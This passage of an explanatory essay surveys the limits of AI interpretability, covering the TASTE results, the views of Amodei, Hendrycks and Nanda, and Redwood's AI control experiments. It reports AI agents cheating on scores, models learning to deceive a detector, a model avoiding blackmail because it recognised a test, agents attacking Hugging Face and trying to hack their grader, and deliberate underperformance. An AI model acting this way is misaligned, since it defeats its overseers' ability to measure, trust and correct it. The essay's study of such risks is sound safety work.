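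With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different questions. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had little time to think and no web access. The judges and the model might both do better with more effort.

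The human figures may matter more. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because the judges felt confident and gave clearly different scores. If safety researchers often disagree about what is worth doing, nobody has a reliable score for training an AI system to do it better. This supports the premise that explanations lack an agreed test, and it limits how much AI can help.

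### When people cannot follow the research

People may also struggle to understand interpretability research that AI systems do. In August 2026, *automated alignment runs are hard to study* described three such projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated when told to raise a score, and they often pursued a metric in ways that missed the purpose of the task. Chen's agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

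*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that using AI agents for alignment research could end badly even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The research is meant to estimate how likely the next model is to be safe. If people can't spot the agents' mistakes, they may combine hundreds of plausible results into a confident but wrong estimate.

An AI system might one day explain another model correctly, but in a form as hard to read as Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker can confirm the proof, but no comparable program can confirm that an explanation of a network includes everything important. That may not matter for some purposes, since an explanation could be useful if it correctly predicted how the model would act in new situations. But people would then trust the explanation because it works, which is the same reason they trust the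 model.

### Training models to be readable

Developers could also narrow the gap by making models easier to interpret. The most direct way is to force most weights to zero, but training such a network to the same ability takes far too much compute. Training an ordinary model with a penalty for anything an interpretability tool flags as suspicious would take less.

Amodei strongly advises against training important models against interpretability tools. He compares interpretability to the hidden test set in machine learning, the examples developers keep out of training so that they can measure performance accurately. Suppose a detector flags deceptive thoughts and training penalises the model each time. The model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the detector misses. The flags would stop in either case, so the developers could not tell which had happened. Repeatedly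 using a detector to choose between versions of a model creates the same problem, though much more slowly.

Lindsey reported in December that the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so models are not becoming more readable on their own, either.

### Amodei's race

In a 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

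He bet that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to find problems in even very advanced AI. He also set a goal for Anthropic that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". By his own dates, powerful AI might therefore arrive several years before a mature way of inspecting it.

He was optimistic partly because of recent results. In one experiment, a team at Anthropic deliberately put a flaw into a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China, so that they could spend part of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

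With a year or less to go, the 2027 goal looks difficult. The tools have found real problems in models before release, but auditors who had Anthropic's language autoencoders usually failed to find a single planted motive, and "most model problems" would include ones nobody has thought of. Lindsey's team now favours practical work, which may bring it closer to reliable detection than its old aim of complete explanations would have, but some of that work may not produce results until 2028.

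Amodei now seems less confident that interpretability can catch up unless AI development slows. In 2025 he doubted that companies could slow down at all, because AI was too valuable. In September 2026 he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ball (2026) calls it a real reversal in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were helping to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. That month VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that AI's creators admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them.

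### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks developers should not rely on understanding networks by studying their individual parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that a model with a huge number of weights probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that a decade of well-funded effort had produced few practical results. Scientists who study other complex systems, such as the weather, usually begin with large-scale patterns instead of individual parts.

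Hendrycks prefers a top-down method called representation engineering. Researchers run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the model is asked to be honest, and find the direction in its activity that separates the two kinds of prompt. They can then use this direction as a detector, or push the activity along it to change the model's behaviour, without identifying the circuits that produce that behaviour.

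A 2023 study of Chinchilla by Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrates his worry. They traced how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question and found parts that seemed to represent an option's position in the list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the model did.

The argument about length is the one Lillicrap and Kording made about brains, and it has the same weakness. Finding out whether a model is lying doesn't require a short account of everything it knows. But researchers have partly moved towards Hendrycks's position since he wrote. The Jacobian lens and the language autoencoders describe a model's activity in words without first breaking it down into parts, and the simple probes that beat sparse autoencoders closely resemble his method. Goodfire's results with single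 neurons are the main recent evidence against his position.

### Nanda's pragmatism

Neel Nanda is less opposed to studying mechanisms but no longer expects a complete account of them. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that no existing approach is likely to give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. An interpretability tool always misses some of a model's activity, so failing to find deception does not prove there is none. He thought the tools were still worth having as one of several safeguards, because they fail in different ways from tests of behaviour.

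Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a research policy. They pick practical safety problems that interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to solve. For example, a team might try to stop a model from recognising when it is being tested, then measure whether its behaviour changes.

This policy responds directly to the argument's second premise by giving interpretability a score. Teams can compete on the same task, as machine learning researchers did with ImageNet. The danger is also the same, since an interpretability method could do well on a practical task without revealing much about how the model works, but Nanda's team accepts that risk. If partial understanding is enough to prevent the worst failures, capability can stay far ahead of complete explanations without causing a disaster.

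### Whether testing behaviour is enough

Other people doubt that developers need to look inside models at all. Regulators approve drugs after trials in patients, even if nobody knows how the drugs work, and employers trust staff without examining their brains. On this view, companies should test models thoroughly, release them gradually and watch what they do.

Amodei answers that tests of behaviour are likely to miss deception. He compares them to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. A drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently avoided blackmail partly because it recognised a test. A developer also can't learn much from a score that the model has altered, and Ball notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the program grading them.

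Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and their colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, have proposed a kind of testing called AI control that avoids part of this problem. They assume that a model may be trying to cause harm and test whether the safeguards around it would stop it, so they don't need to know its actual goals. In their first experiments, published in 2023, GPT-4 wrote computer programs and a weaker model that they trusted checked them for hidden flaws. To simulate a harmful model, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to slip flaws past the checker.

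This works as long as the people playing the enemy can find attacks at least as good as the model's own. Today's models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, so developers may not be able to count on that for long. Developers also need to know that a model is really trying when they measure what it can do, because a model that deliberately does badly would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Someone who could read the model's internal activity might be able to tell whether it was trying.
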